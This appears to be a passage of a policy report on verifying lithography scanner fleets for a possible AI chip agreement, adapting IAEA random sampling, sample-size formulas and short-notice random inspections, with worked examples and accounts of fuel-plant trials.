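# Random sampling and short-notice inspections for large fleets of chipmaking lithography scanners

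## What are lithography scanners, and why would inspectors have to sample them?

A lithography scanner is a machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Nearly every chip factory, or fab, depends on scanners, and the most advanced chips depend on the most advanced scanners. Governments that agreed to limit AI chip production could therefore try to count the scanners and monitor how they are used. Their inspectors would face thousands of machines in hundreds of fabs, far more than they could examine closely at once.

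The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long had the same difficulty with nuclear items. It checks a random sample of them and carries out some inspections on random dates with little or no warning. Nobody inspects scanners this way today, so how well the IAEA's methods would work for them can only be calculated, and the result depends on the assumptions used.

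### What a scanner does

Fabs build chips layer by layer. For each layer, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, the fab deposits a material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive film, prints a pattern in the film, and etches away the excess material to leave the circuit pattern. The scanner prints the pattern by projecting light through or from a blueprint of it (the mask), shrinking the image, and focusing it on the wafer. It then moves the wafer slightly and prints again. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take six months and hundreds of steps.

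The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of that feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k1 accounts for the rest of the process. Shorter wavelengths and larger apertures print smaller features. The three classes of scanner differ mainly in these two quantities.

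EUV (extreme ultraviolet) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres and mirrors with an NA of 0.33 or, in the newest machines, 0.55. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) scanners use light of 193 nanometres and keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the NA to about 1.35. Dry DUV scanners use no water, work at 193, 248 or 365 nanometres, and print the coarser layers. (Light of 365 nanometres is outside the deep ultraviolet, but ASML sells those machines in its DUV range, and this report counts them as DUV.) At equal k1, an EUV scanner with an NA of 0.33 prints features less than a third as wide as an immersion scanner does.

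Scanner classes do not correspond exactly to kinds of chip. Immersion scanners can use several exposures per layer (multiple patterning) to print layers that an EUV scanner prints in one. Chips that need EUV also need the other classes. In *Business model and capital allocation strategy*, ASML's finance chief, Dassen (2024), estimates an average of about 20 EUV exposures per advanced logic chip in 2025 and about five per DRAM memory chip. DUV scanners print most of the remaining layers. An agreement that covered only EUV scanners would still allow multiple patterning on immersion scanners, while one that covered every dry scanner would affect the production of car parts and household electronics.

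### Why limits on AI chips might run through scanners

A state will hesitate to limit itself if it cannot tell whether its rivals do the same. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examined how far states could check compliance with five families of possible AI agreements, ranging from sharing knowledge to regulating development and deployment. They argue for starting with hardware because, of AI's three crucial inputs (data, algorithms and computing chips), only chips are physical assets on which states can readily place verifiable controls.

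Harack and colleagues' most developed scheme works at the data centre, with special verification hardware next to the AI chips and a jointly verified facility that runs the sensitive checks. They also include human inspectors among the components of a verification system, and argue that strict governance of even one part of the AI value chain can be useful. Chip production is an obvious candidate. They assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, inspectors would have to find and check small sites as well as large ones, and counting chips where they are made becomes more attractive.

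Scanners suit the purpose because they are few, expensive and hard to copy. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the price of an EUV scanner at hundreds of millions of dollars. ASML buys its critical optics from a single supplier, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT. As of the committee's report, which used data up to spring 2025, China had not produced a commercially viable DUV or EUV machine of its own.

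Export controls already exploit this position. The Netherlands has refused to let EUV scanners go to China, and the committee wants exporters of chipmaking equipment to add location-tracking technology to it. Under an export control, unlike an arms-control agreement, the buyer hasn't agreed to anything, so inspectors have no right to enter the fab. Random sampling like the IAEA's requires a state to have declared its machines and accepted visits.

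Controlling scanners would do nothing about AI chips that already exist. A scanner that prints AI processors can also print phone processors the next day, so a count of scanners gives an upper limit on chip production but doesn't show what the fabs actually produce.

### How many scanners there are, and where

*DUV 產品和商業機會* (Boom, 2024), an investor presentation by the head of ASML's DUV business, put the company's machines in the field at more than 6,000, including more than 1,300 immersion scanners. ASML sold 380 new lithography systems in 2024 and 300 in 2025 (ASML, 2026), and another 153 in the first half of 2026 (ASML, 2026). Adding the 2025 and 2026 sales to the presentation's figure gives a fleet of roughly 6,450 or more by the middle of 2026, less any machines that owners had scrapped. Owners scrap few machines, and about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still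 in use.

These sales figures help check low estimates of the number of scanners. If the world had only 2,000, the 833 new machines that ASML sold between January 2024 and June 2026 would make up more than 40% of them. That seems unlikely, because scanners stay in use for decades. The 535 "system sales" on the overview page for 2025 in ASML's accounts include machines that measure and inspect wafers. Only 327 were lithography systems, and 27 of those were second-hand.

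ASML's *Financial performance* reports sales of 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems in 2025, compared with 44 and 374 in 2024. About 34% of the DUV systems sold in 2024 were immersion scanners, according to ASML's *Presentation Investor Relations Q4 FY 2024* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives 131 immersion scanners for 2025. The total size of the EUV fleet is harder to find. The website Live in the Future, a secondary source, puts it at roughly 280 machines worldwide. At the 2025 sales rate, a fleet of 280 would pass 300 within five months.

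| Class | ASML machines in the field | ASML sales, 2024 | ASML sales, 2025 | ASML's assumed market share, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | roughly 280 | 44 | 48 | 100% |
| Immersion DUV | more than 1,300 (late 2024) | about 127 | 131 | 90% |
| Dry DUV | about 4,400 (the remainder) | about 247 | about 148 | 65% |

The last column, which comes from Dassen, allows a rough estimate of how many scanners come from the two Japanese makers, Nikon and Canon. If ASML's share of the machines in the field equalled its assumed share of the 2030 market, other makers would account for about 140 immersion scanners and 2,400 dry ones, and the world fleet would total about 8,500. This estimate is crude because shares of future sales may not match shares of old machines, and may refer to money rather than units. Still, the pattern fits the House Select Committee on the CCP's finding that ASML holds about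 83% of the lithography market while Nikon and Canon remain strong in older kinds of chip.

The fleet will keep growing. ASML had planned to raise its production capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, and customers were still raising their forecasts (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

Scanners are concentrated in a few companies and countries, especially the most advanced ones. In August 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC estimated that it owned about half of all active EUV machines (Cutress 2020, *TSMC*). That estimate is old, and memory makers have bought many EUV scanners since. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* gives China 33% of ASML's sales in 2025, South Korea 25%, Taiwan 22% and the United States 12%. The article presents these as shares of units, but they look more like shares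 of revenue. China's share of machines has probably been higher in recent years, since the committee found that China bought most of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024 and most of the dry ones in both 2023 and 2024.

Inspectors might cover much of the EUV fleet by visiting a few large sites. The dry scanners, some of which were designed in the early 1990s, are spread across many older fabs with few machines each, so inspecting them would take far more travel per machine.

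### Four ways to break the agreement

Suppose each state hands over a list of its scanners, with the location, model and permitted use of every machine. An owner could then cheat in four ways.

A declared scanner may be missing. For example, the list may show 20 machines in a fab when only 19 are there. The reason can be innocent, because owners sell machines they no longer need, and ASML's *Customer support* lists relocation as a standard service. An inspector who finds a machine missing has to rule out a late update to the list before calling it a violation.

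The owner might also leave a dummy in a scanner's place, or strip the scanner of parts so that it no longer works. ASML designs its scanners to share modules, which Boom presented to investors as a way to cut costs and reuse more parts. A violator could therefore use components from a declared scanner to keep a hidden one running.

In the third kind of violation, the owner keeps the scanner intact and in place but uses it to make undeclared chips. Inspectors can never detect this by counting scanners. An extra product would attract less notice in the mainstream fab described in Boom's slides, which makes 1,500 different products, than in the advanced fab, which makes 40.

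Finally, the owner may never have declared the scanner. It could be in an unlisted building, or in a listed fab behind a door that the inspectors have no reason to open.

Random sampling cannot find the fourth violation, an undeclared scanner. Inspectors draw their sample from the list of declared scanners, which statisticians call the sampling frame. Sampling can find defects, which are scanners on the list that differ from their declarations. Missing and stripped scanners are defects, and so are scanners with undeclared output if the declaration covers output. An undeclared scanner is not on the list, so inspectors cannot select it however many scanners they check. They need other means to find it, such as sales records, satellite images or intelligence. The burden of proof is also lopsided when a state must show that something does not exist, which Harack and colleagues count among the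 general difficulties of AI verification.

### A model fleet and a first sample

The inspection calculations use an illustrative model fleet of 5,000 declared scanners, with 20 in each of 250 fabs. Of these scanners, 300 are EUV and the rest are immersion or dry DUV. The EUV number is close to the rough estimate for the real fleet, but the total is smaller than ASML's fleet alone, as it might be if an agreement exempted the oldest dry scanners. The number of fabs and the even spread are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, and they aren't based on a census of real fabs.

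Checking all 5,000 scanners in the model fleet would be slow and, if the check stopped the machine, expensive. One team spending a week in each fab would need almost five years to visit them all once. Meanwhile, owners could move scanners from fabs the team had yet to visit to fabs it had already left, or the other way around. ASML says a stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. Even at €1,000 a minute, stopping every scanner for an hour would cost €300 million. Inspecting scanners only by eye would cost far less, but would not always detect a good dummy.

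So consider a single fab in which two of the 20 declared scanners are missing. Inspectors draw five names from the list at random and ask to see those machines. The chance that all five are in order is

18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16 = 0.55

which leaves a 45% chance that the sample includes at least one of the missing scanners. This is the selection probability. With ten checks instead of five it rises to 76%.

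An empty space is easy to recognise, but the owner could instead put convincing dummies in the two places. If the inspectors' check exposes a dummy only half the time, the identification probability is one-half. The detection probability, which is the chance that the inspectors both select a dummy and recognise it, is then only 24% with five checks. A better check or a larger sample can raise the detection probability, and inspectors with a fixed budget have to choose how much to spend on each.

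The example also shows why sampling could work for a large fleet. If a tenth of the model fleet's scanners were missing, or 500 out of 5,000, five random checks would still have a 41% chance of selecting at least one of them. That is almost as good as in the single fab, although the list is 250 times as long. The chance depends far more on the share of scanners that are missing than on the length of the list. A careful violator would therefore remove very few. If only one scanner out of 5,000 were missing, five checks would have a one in a thousand chance of selecting it. Inspectors have to decide how small a violation they need to catch before they can say how many scanners to check.

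## How does the IAEA decide how many items to check?

The IAEA first chooses the smallest diversion it wants to detect and the probability of detecting it, then calculates the number of checks. The example of the fab with two missing scanners went in the opposite order, starting with the number of checks and calculating the detection probability from it. The IAEA's method is called attributes sampling because each check is an attributes test, meaning one with a yes-or-no answer.

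The check can be crude. An IAEA technical manual on statistics (1982) gives the example of tipping a container to judge whether its weight roughly matches the operator's records. It is also enough to confirm with a radiation instrument that a container holds uranium of roughly the right enrichment.

### From a goal quantity to a number of defects

Inspectors first sort the items on the operator's list into strata. The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) defines a stratum as a group of items that are physically and chemically similar and whose declared contents are based on the same accounting method. Fuel assemblies ready for a reactor might form one stratum and drums of uranium powder another. The sample-size calculation treats all items in a stratum as holding the same amount of material, so they should be as alike as possible.

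The IAEA next sets the goal quantity, M. For nuclear material this is usually one significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further before using it in a weapon. These amounts allow for processing losses and are not critical masses. At each facility, inspectors want to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity between one full inventory and the next.

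Inspectors then convert M into a number of items. Operators make innocent mistakes in their records, but the IAEA manual uses the worst case, in which every false entry hides a diversion. Each falsified item is another chance of getting caught, so a diverter would falsify as few as possible by taking everything from each one. If each item holds an amount x, the diverter has to falsify M/x items. Rounded up, this is D, the number of defects the sample must be designed to detect.

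Suppose that a store contains 160 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of uranium fuel rods, and that each holds 450 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, or 18 kg of uranium-235. To obtain 75 kg of uranium-235, the diverter has to empty or remove five assemblies, since 75 divided by 18 is 4.17.

A count would reveal five missing assemblies, so the diverter would leave dummies in their place. The IAEA glossary lists this among the known ways of concealing a diversion. The inspectors need to find at least one of the five dummies among 160 assemblies without examining them all.

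### The sample-size formula

The last choice is β, the non-detection probability that the inspectors will accept. If they want a 90% chance of finding a dummy, β is 0.1. They then calculate the sample size n for a stratum of N items from the chance that a random sample contains no defect.

One way to calculate that chance is to go through the defects one by one and ask whether each is among the items that the inspectors leave unchecked. They leave N − n items out of N, so the first defect escapes with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, the second has to be one of the remaining N − n − 1 unchecked items, out of N − 1 items in all. Continuing through all D defects gives

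β = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)

This result is exact when inspectors never check the same item twice, which is called sampling without replacement. It is the zero-defect case of the hypergeometric distribution. For the fab with 20 scanners, two of them missing and five checked, it gives 15/20 × 14/19 = 0.55, the same answer as multiplying the probabilities for the five draws.

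The exact expression is awkward to solve for n. But if D is small compared with N, its factors are all nearly equal, and replacing every one of them with the first gives

β ≈ (1 − n/N)^D

Solving for n produces the formula that the IAEA uses, with the result rounded up to the next whole number:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

For the fuel store with β at 0.1, the fifth root of 0.1 is 0.631. Inspectors can therefore leave 63.1% of the assemblies unchecked, because the chance that all five dummies are in that part of the store is 0.631 to the fifth power, or 0.1. They have to check the other 36.9%, which is 59.05 assemblies, rounded up to 60.

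*An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* (Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann) uses the same relation as the first step of a plan in which inspectors apply more and more sensitive instruments to smaller and smaller samples.

The formula holds only if the inspectors choose items at random, with every item equally likely to be chosen. If they checked every third assembly along a row instead, an operator who had worked out the pattern could put the dummies in the positions they skipped.

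A single defect in the sample counts as detection. The IAEA manual uses this rule because it keeps the sample as small as possible. A plan that tolerated one or two defects would need more checks to reach the same detection probability. Inspectors then decide how to respond. They might examine the whole stratum, or let the operator correct the records and come back soon afterwards. According to the manual, they would most likely work out how much missing material the defects could account for. The 2022 glossary also provides for a follow-up sample, whose size is calculated after the first defects are found.

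### High, medium and low

The IAEA commonly uses three verification levels, high, medium and low, with intended detection probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. In the fuel store, these require inspectors to check 60, 21 and 7 assemblies. Moving from the low level to the high one takes more than eight times as many checks but makes detection only four and a half times as likely. Each additional assembly raises the detection probability by a little less than the one before, because the sample is more likely to contain a dummy already.

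The statistics don't determine which level is right. The IAEA sets performance targets for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain time. Where it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can apply some measures at reduced levels. In the glossary's example for fresh fuel, inspectors might count the items and check enough of them to have a 50% chance of detecting gross defects. In this store, they would need to check 21 assemblies.

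These levels are effectively selection probabilities, because they assume an identification probability of 100%. This is reasonable for an assembly with no uranium, but less so for one missing a few rods, a partial defect that takes a measurement to find.

This happens in the worked example. Four assemblies hold 72 kg, so the diverter needs only 3 kg more from the fifth. If inspectors cannot recognise such a small loss, they can find only four defects, and their 60 checks have an 85% chance of selecting at least one of them instead of the intended 90%.

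### How accurate is the formula?

The approximation never gives too small a sample. In the exact expression, every factor after the first is smaller than the first, so the true chance of missing all the defects is lower than the formula implies. For 60 assemblies out of 160, the exact selection probability is 90.8%. Checking 59 would be enough, at 90.3%, but 58 would fall just short. At the medium and low levels, the exact calculation gives the same sample sizes as the formula, 21 and 7 assemblies.

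The IAEA manual includes a closer approximation for cases where each check is expensive:

n = ½ × (1 − β^(1/D)) × (2N − D + 1)

This gives 58.3 for the fuel store at the high level, which rounds up to 59, the exact answer. By comparison, the simpler formula overstates the number of items to check by (D − 1)/2 times the fraction of items checked. That fraction falls as D rises, so the overstatement stays small. At the 90% level, it never exceeds 1.2 items, however long the list.

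Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, tested the formula as part of an IAEA review of its own statistical methods. In all cases relevant to safeguards, the exact calculation gave the same sample size as the formula or one that was one to three items smaller. They found the exact method slightly more complicated but practical, and attractive where samples are expensive. Checking three fewer items could make a large difference when the sample is seven, though it hardly matters when the sample is 470.

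The relative error is largest in short lists with many defects. If eight items out of ten are false and β is 0.05, the formula gives a sample of four. Any three items must include a defect, since only two are genuine, and checking just two gives a 98% chance of finding one. The IAEA manual notes that a sample never needs to be larger than N − D + 1, the number of genuine items plus one.

Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, compared several approximations that auditors of nuclear material use to calculate sample size, and warned that they can make the sample too small as well as too large. A sample that is too small is the worse mistake, because it leaves the auditor more confident than the evidence allows. The IAEA's formula cannot make the sample too small as long as D is correct, but if D is too high, the sample will be too small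 however accurate the approximation is.

### Why the number of defects matters so much

The table shows how the sample for the same 160 items changes with the number of items that a diverter has to falsify.

| Items that must be falsified (D) | Sample for 90% | Sample for 50% | Sample for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 80 | 32 |
| 2 | 110 | 47 | 17 |
| 5 | 60 | 21 | 7 |
| 10 | 33 | 11 | 4 |
| 20 | 18 | 6 | 2 |

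In the first row, sampling saves little work. If one item is enough for the diverter, the chance of selecting it equals the share of items that the inspectors check, so a 90% chance means checking 90% of the list. This would happen in a store of plutonium containers if each held 8 kg or more. Inspectors can then either check everything or find a way to make each check require very little effort. Seals and cameras help with the second option. If they show that nobody has opened or moved a container since inspectors last verified it, there is less need to measure it again.

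The fraction of the list that inspectors must check falls quickly as the number of defects, D, rises. It equals 1 − β^(1/D), which does not depend on the list's length, N, so a single table can serve for any list. *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, an American technical report, tabulates this fraction for values of D up to 11,000.

The size of the sample, like the chance of selecting a missing scanner in the model fleet, depends mainly on the share of items that are defective. For large D, the formula simplifies to

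n ≈ −ln(β) × N/D

where ln is the natural logarithm. D/N is the share of items that the diverter must falsify, and −ln(β) is 2.3 at the high level, 0.69 at the medium level and 0.22 at the low one. If the diverter has to falsify 1% of a long list, the inspectors need about 230, 69 or 22 checks, and it makes little difference whether the list has ten thousand items or a million.

Suppose the list in the earlier example, with five defects in 160 items, grows a hundredfold to 16,000. If the number of defects grows in proportion, to 500, the sample needed for a 90% chance of detection rises only from 60 to 74. If the diverter still needs just five items, the sample rises to 5,905. A small sample is therefore enough for a long list only if the smallest violation that matters involves many items.

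The IAEA has little freedom in choosing a goal quantity, because its significant quantities depend on how much material a bomb requires, regardless of how much a state owns. An agreement on scanners would have no such physical threshold, so its parties would have to agree on a goal quantity.

### What if the diverter spreads the theft over several strata?

The formula sets a sample size for each stratum that is large enough to detect the diversion if the whole goal quantity is missing from that stratum. A diverter could instead take a little from each stratum, so that the chance of detection in any one of them is low.

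A diverter does not improve his chance of escaping detection by splitting the goal quantity across several strata. The IAEA manual shows that if he takes a fraction f of the goal quantity from a stratum, the chance that the sample there misses the diversion is β^f, where β is the chance of missing it if he takes the whole goal quantity from one stratum. His chance of escaping detection in every stratum is the product of these terms. Since the fractions add up to one, the product is β.

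The manual checks this with a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel. The plant has 67,730 items in seven strata, the goal quantity is 1,500 kg of uranium, and β is 0.05. The formula gives 994 items to check in total, about 1.5% of the list. In one diversion strategy, the diverter takes 400 kg from the first stratum, 1,000 kg from the second and 100 kg from the sixth. He has a 45% chance of escaping detection in the first stratum, 14% in the second and 81% in the sixth, but only a 4.9% chance of escaping in all three.

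At the same plant, sample size follows the amount of material more closely than the number of items. The first stratum has 12,000 items of 20 kg each, and the second has 47,760 items of 5 kg each. The second stratum has about four times as many items, but the two hold almost the same amount of uranium, and their samples are 470 and 475 items.

The manual also uses game theory. The diverter spreads the theft to give himself the best chance of escaping detection, and the inspectors choose the sample sizes that make this best chance as small as possible. For the two largest strata, this method gives 479 and 477 items, very close to the formula's results. The formula was not designed as the solution to a game, but the close agreement means that a diverter gains almost nothing from knowing its sample sizes, provided he does not know which items the inspectors will draw.

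### When items differ in content

The IAEA assumes that all items in a stratum hold the same amount of material. In *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, Jaech and Donoho (1989) pointed out that this is generally wrong to some extent, and worked out how to adjust the sample size. They first treated items whose weights cluster around a few typical values, then more general patterns.

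When items hold unequal amounts of material, a diverter can choose the fullest ones and so needs fewer of them. In *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) modelled a diverter who reaches a significant quantity by emptying as few items as possible when contents vary at random. The number of emptied items then varies too, and so does the sample size that inspectors need. They therefore judged a sampling plan by two averages: the expected sample size, which measures inspection effort, and the expected selection probability, which measures effectiveness.

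Suppose instead that half of the fuel store's 160 assemblies hold 24 kg of uranium-235 and the other half hold 12 kg. The average is still 18 kg, so inspectors who use the average still expect five defects and check 60 assemblies. But the diverter can now reach 75 kg with four of the fuller assemblies, and a sample of 60 has an 85% chance of including at least one of them. To restore the 90% chance with a single sample from the whole store, the inspectors would have to check 70 assemblies, or 71 by the formula.

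Sorting the assemblies into two strata works better. The formula gives 36 of the fuller assemblies and 23 of the others, 59 in all, one fewer than the original sample. If the diverter takes everything from either group, the inspectors have a more than 91% chance of selecting a dummy.

Rounding D up to a whole number in each stratum, as the 2022 glossary does, leaves a small gap. A diverter who replaces three of the fuller assemblies and one of the others also reaches 75 kg, and the selection probability against this mixture is only 88.5%. The proof that spreading a theft does not help the diverter uses M/x without rounding, which is how the 1982 manual calculates its samples. Without rounding, the samples are 42 and 25 assemblies, eight more checks in total, and a diverter who reaches 75 kg with any mixture of the two kinds has less than an 8% chance of escaping selection.

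## How do short-notice random inspections work at fuel fabrication plants?

The sample-size formula assumes that inspectors can choose from every item on the list. That is realistic for a storage site, where items stay put, but not for a nuclear fuel fabrication plant. Uranium keeps moving through the plant, and most of a year's output has left by the time inspectors come to check the inventory.

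The IAEA's remedy is the short-notice random inspection (SNRI). Inspectors arrive on a random date with little or no warning and compare a sample of items with declarations the operator made before knowing they would come. Under certain conditions, the results also support a conclusion about the fuel that passed through the plant while no inspector was there.

### Why a yearly inventory check is not enough

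A plant that makes fuel for ordinary power reactors often receives its uranium as uranium hexafluoride, in large cylinders. The plant converts this into oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, loads the pellets into rods and bundles the rods into fuel assemblies. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) notes that inspectors usually check the whole inventory once a year, and that the flow of material in and out between checks is often larger than the amount in process.

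*Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) describes a Westinghouse plant whose records covered about 1,000 assemblies in six months. Only about 160 of them were in the plant at a typical inspection. At that rate, a single inventory check would reach about 8% of a year's assemblies.

Once a year, inspectors check whether the plant's books balance. They take the uranium present at the previous check, add receipts, subtract shipments, and compare the result with what they find. An operator can therefore hide a diversion by falsifying the receipts or shipments. For example, the operator might understate the uranium in a cylinder and keep the difference, or ship dummy assemblies and declare them as genuine. The books would still balance, however carefully the inspectors measured the remaining stock.

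An operator can also hide a loss of uranium by borrowing some from another plant during an inspection, so that the inspectors count the same material twice.

*Some remarks relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)* (Murphey, Emeigh and Lessler, 1991) describes SNRIs as a way for the IAEA to make technically valid statements about a plant's receipts and shipments without a resident inspector. A resident inspector could check every cylinder on arrival and every assembly on departure, but the IAEA cannot afford to keep one at every plant.

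### How much warning operators get

Under the normal rules, a plant that makes only low-enriched fuel, with uranium enriched to 5% or less, gets a week's notice of a routine inspection. This rule comes from paragraph 83(c) of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document that sets out what safeguards agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should contain. The paragraph requires at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice everywhere else.

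Paragraph 84 makes an exception that lets the IAEA carry out a portion of its routine inspections with no notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". In doing so, the IAEA must take account of the operator's plans. Where practicable, it must also tell the state periodically in which general periods to expect inspections, though not on which days.

It was unclear for some time how far this right extended. According to Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, the IAEA concluded in the 1990s that its existing agreements allowed unannounced inspections at strategic points in declared facilities.

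The IAEA glossary distinguishes an inspection's timing from how much notice the operator gets. A random inspection takes place on a date chosen by chance, but the operator may still get the normal notice. This can be the case for a random interim inspection, which falls between two full inventory checks. A short-notice inspection comes with less notice than paragraph 83 requires, and an unannounced one comes with none. An SNRI is both random and short-notice.

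Enrichment plants have a different arrangement, called limited frequency unannounced access (LFUA). It came out of the Hexapartite Safeguards Project of 1980 to 1983, in which the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom and the holders of centrifuge technology agreed on how to inspect plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. According to *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006), operators agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls, where the centrifuges run, within two hours. The project expected 4 to 12 such visits a year at plants up to about the size that Boyer, Gordon and Jo later modelled.

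During an LFUA visit, inspectors look for signs that a plant is secretly enriching uranium beyond the declared level. They can look around the hall, monitor radiation and take environmental samples, under terms of access that also protect the operator's technical secrets. During an SNRI, inspectors instead check whether particular cylinders or assemblies match the operator's declarations.

Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* also requires operators to give inspectors access to a facility within two hours of their arrival for an unannounced inspection.

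### From a sample to the whole flow

Surprise alone does not entitle inspectors to draw conclusions about fuel they never saw. Fishbone and colleagues set out three conditions for that:

- Every item must be available for selection.
- The operator must declare the nuclear material in each item before knowing which items the inspectors will check.
- The operator must not alter an item's identity or content between learning that the inspectors have chosen it and the check itself.

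The operator agrees to keep each cylinder or assembly on site for a set period after declaring it, called the residence time, so that every item is available for inspection. The IAEA then lists possible inspection dates, close enough together that every item is on site for at least one of them, and picks the actual dates from the list at random. With a residence time of seven days, one possible date a week is enough. Most assemblies will still leave before an inspector comes, but the operator cannot know in advance which ones. *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*, by Lu and Teichmann, describes how such schedules can meet a required detection probability while using inspectors' time more efficiently.

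The operator submits a declaration to the mailbox at frequent intervals, usually daily, and nobody can alter it afterwards. He therefore has to commit himself before he knows whether there will be an inspection. Without the mailbox, he could delay declaring a cylinder of uranium that arrived on Monday. If inspectors came on Tuesday, he would declare its true content. If nobody had come by the time the uranium went into the process, he could declare less and keep the difference.

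Both ideas are older than the trials at fuel plants. Gordon and Sanborn introduced them in 1984 for a centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, following a suggestion from their colleague Brenner.

The notice also has to be much shorter than the residence time. If both were seven days, every assembly still within its residence time when the inspectors arrived would be one that the operator had declared after learning of the visit. Even without knowing which assemblies the inspectors would pick, he could declare everything truthfully that week and falsify some other week's production.

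Inspectors put temporary seals on the items they have chosen to prevent alterations before they can measure them. The operator could still alter or remove items between the inspectors' arrival and the sealing. For enrichment plants, Boyer and colleagues propose cameras that the IAEA could switch on at the start of an inspection, to record any attempt to remove undeclared cylinders before the inspectors reach them.

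Murphey and colleagues examined whether the conditions would hold in practice. According to Sanborn and Lu, Murphey's group warned that short residence times could undermine the calculated detection probabilities, and that inspectors also had to consider that an operator might substitute one item for another. Both problems came up in the trials.

### Trials at fuel plants

By the early 1990s SNRIs had official backing. The 1990 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty invited the IAEA to study randomised inspections, and the agency endorsed them in its criteria for 1991 to 1995 for checking flows at fuel plants and confirming that nobody had borrowed material. It was not yet clear whether they would be practical at a working factory.

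The first trial took place at a General Electric plant in the United States in 1989 and 1990. Inspectors came on two hours' notice, following a random schedule that in theory gave every item passing through the plant some chance of being checked. They measured uranium hexafluoride coming in, and powder and pellets going out. They could not measure complete assemblies, so they measured individual rods and tried to trace them as workers built them into assemblies.

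The trial did not meet its goal of verifying the whole flow, because the IAEA had not put all the conditions for short-notice random inspections in place. Sanborn and Lu say that one missing condition was a mailbox.

#### Westinghouse, 1993

The Westinghouse trial, in Columbia, South Carolina, added a mailbox, which was a desktop computer sealed in an aluminium box with its keyboard inside and openings only for a floppy-disk drive and the cables. Each day staff switched the computer on and inserted a diskette with the latest changes, and the plant also faxed data to Vienna. For each assembly, they reported its production ("birth"), any change to its accounts, its packing ("death") and its shipment. The computer added its own date to every entry.

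Over six months the mailbox recorded about 2,700 of these events. For assemblies produced after February, about 80% of entries came one day after the event and about 15% came three days after, because nobody submitted data at weekends. Long delays would have been a serious weakness, since an assembly could have left the plant before the operator declared it. No assembly did, but the birth declarations for about ten assemblies (1%) came on the same day they were packed.

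Inspectors made eight unannounced visits between March and August 1993 and took great care to keep the dates secret. They usually travelled straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office, according to *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1995), a later paper on the same trial.

On arrival, the inspectors asked for the plant's own inventory list, which took staff an hour and a quarter on average to produce. They also unsealed the mailbox and copied the new data. Software on a portable computer combined the list and the new data with the inventory from the previous visit and marked the assemblies that were still within their residence time. The inspectors drew a few of these assemblies at random, found them in the store and sealed them. These steps took about three hours on average, not counting the visits when the inspectors left the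 selection until the second day. They made most of the measurements after the first day, and each inspection lasted two or three days.

The mailbox data, the plant's list and the items on the floor did not always agree, even though the plant was well run and had volunteered for the trial. The mismatches had causes unrelated to diversion: production continued during the inspections, the software had limitations, some items were out of reach and some data were wrong. Inspectors had to go through source documents and ask staff for more information to resolve them.

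Residence time was the hardest condition to meet. The plant was supposed to hold each assembly for seven days from February to June and for four days in July and August, but it could not always do so. Of the assemblies packed during the trial, about 1.5% had stayed for one day, about 20% for four days or fewer, and about 40% for seven days or fewer.

Sanborn and Lu judge the trial largely successful and say that inspectors could have checked all but a small percentage of items. That is compatible with the figures for assemblies. An assembly that leaves after three days is less likely to be checked, but inspectors can still check it if they happen to come on one of those days.

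#### ABB Atom, 1995 to 1996

The Swedish company ABB Atom hosted a trial with a different design. Its plant could plan further ahead, so each week it declared its plans for the coming week. Inspectors could check almost all the material in the plant, apart from scrap and waste, instead of only what came in and went out. They had access to the process within 30 minutes. For most checks they took samples for destructive analysis, and they grouped material by "project", meaning a fixed batch for one customer.

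This avoided the problem with residence times, since inspectors could also find the material at other stages of production. But material from one project could still be substituted for material from another, and the IAEA lacked the resources to take enough samples for an adequate chance of detecting defects. The trial's own report was nevertheless very optimistic, finding the approach cost-effective, a gain for safeguards and popular with the operator. The finding on cost is hard to assess without knowing what an adequate number of samples would have cost.

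#### Checking several plants at once

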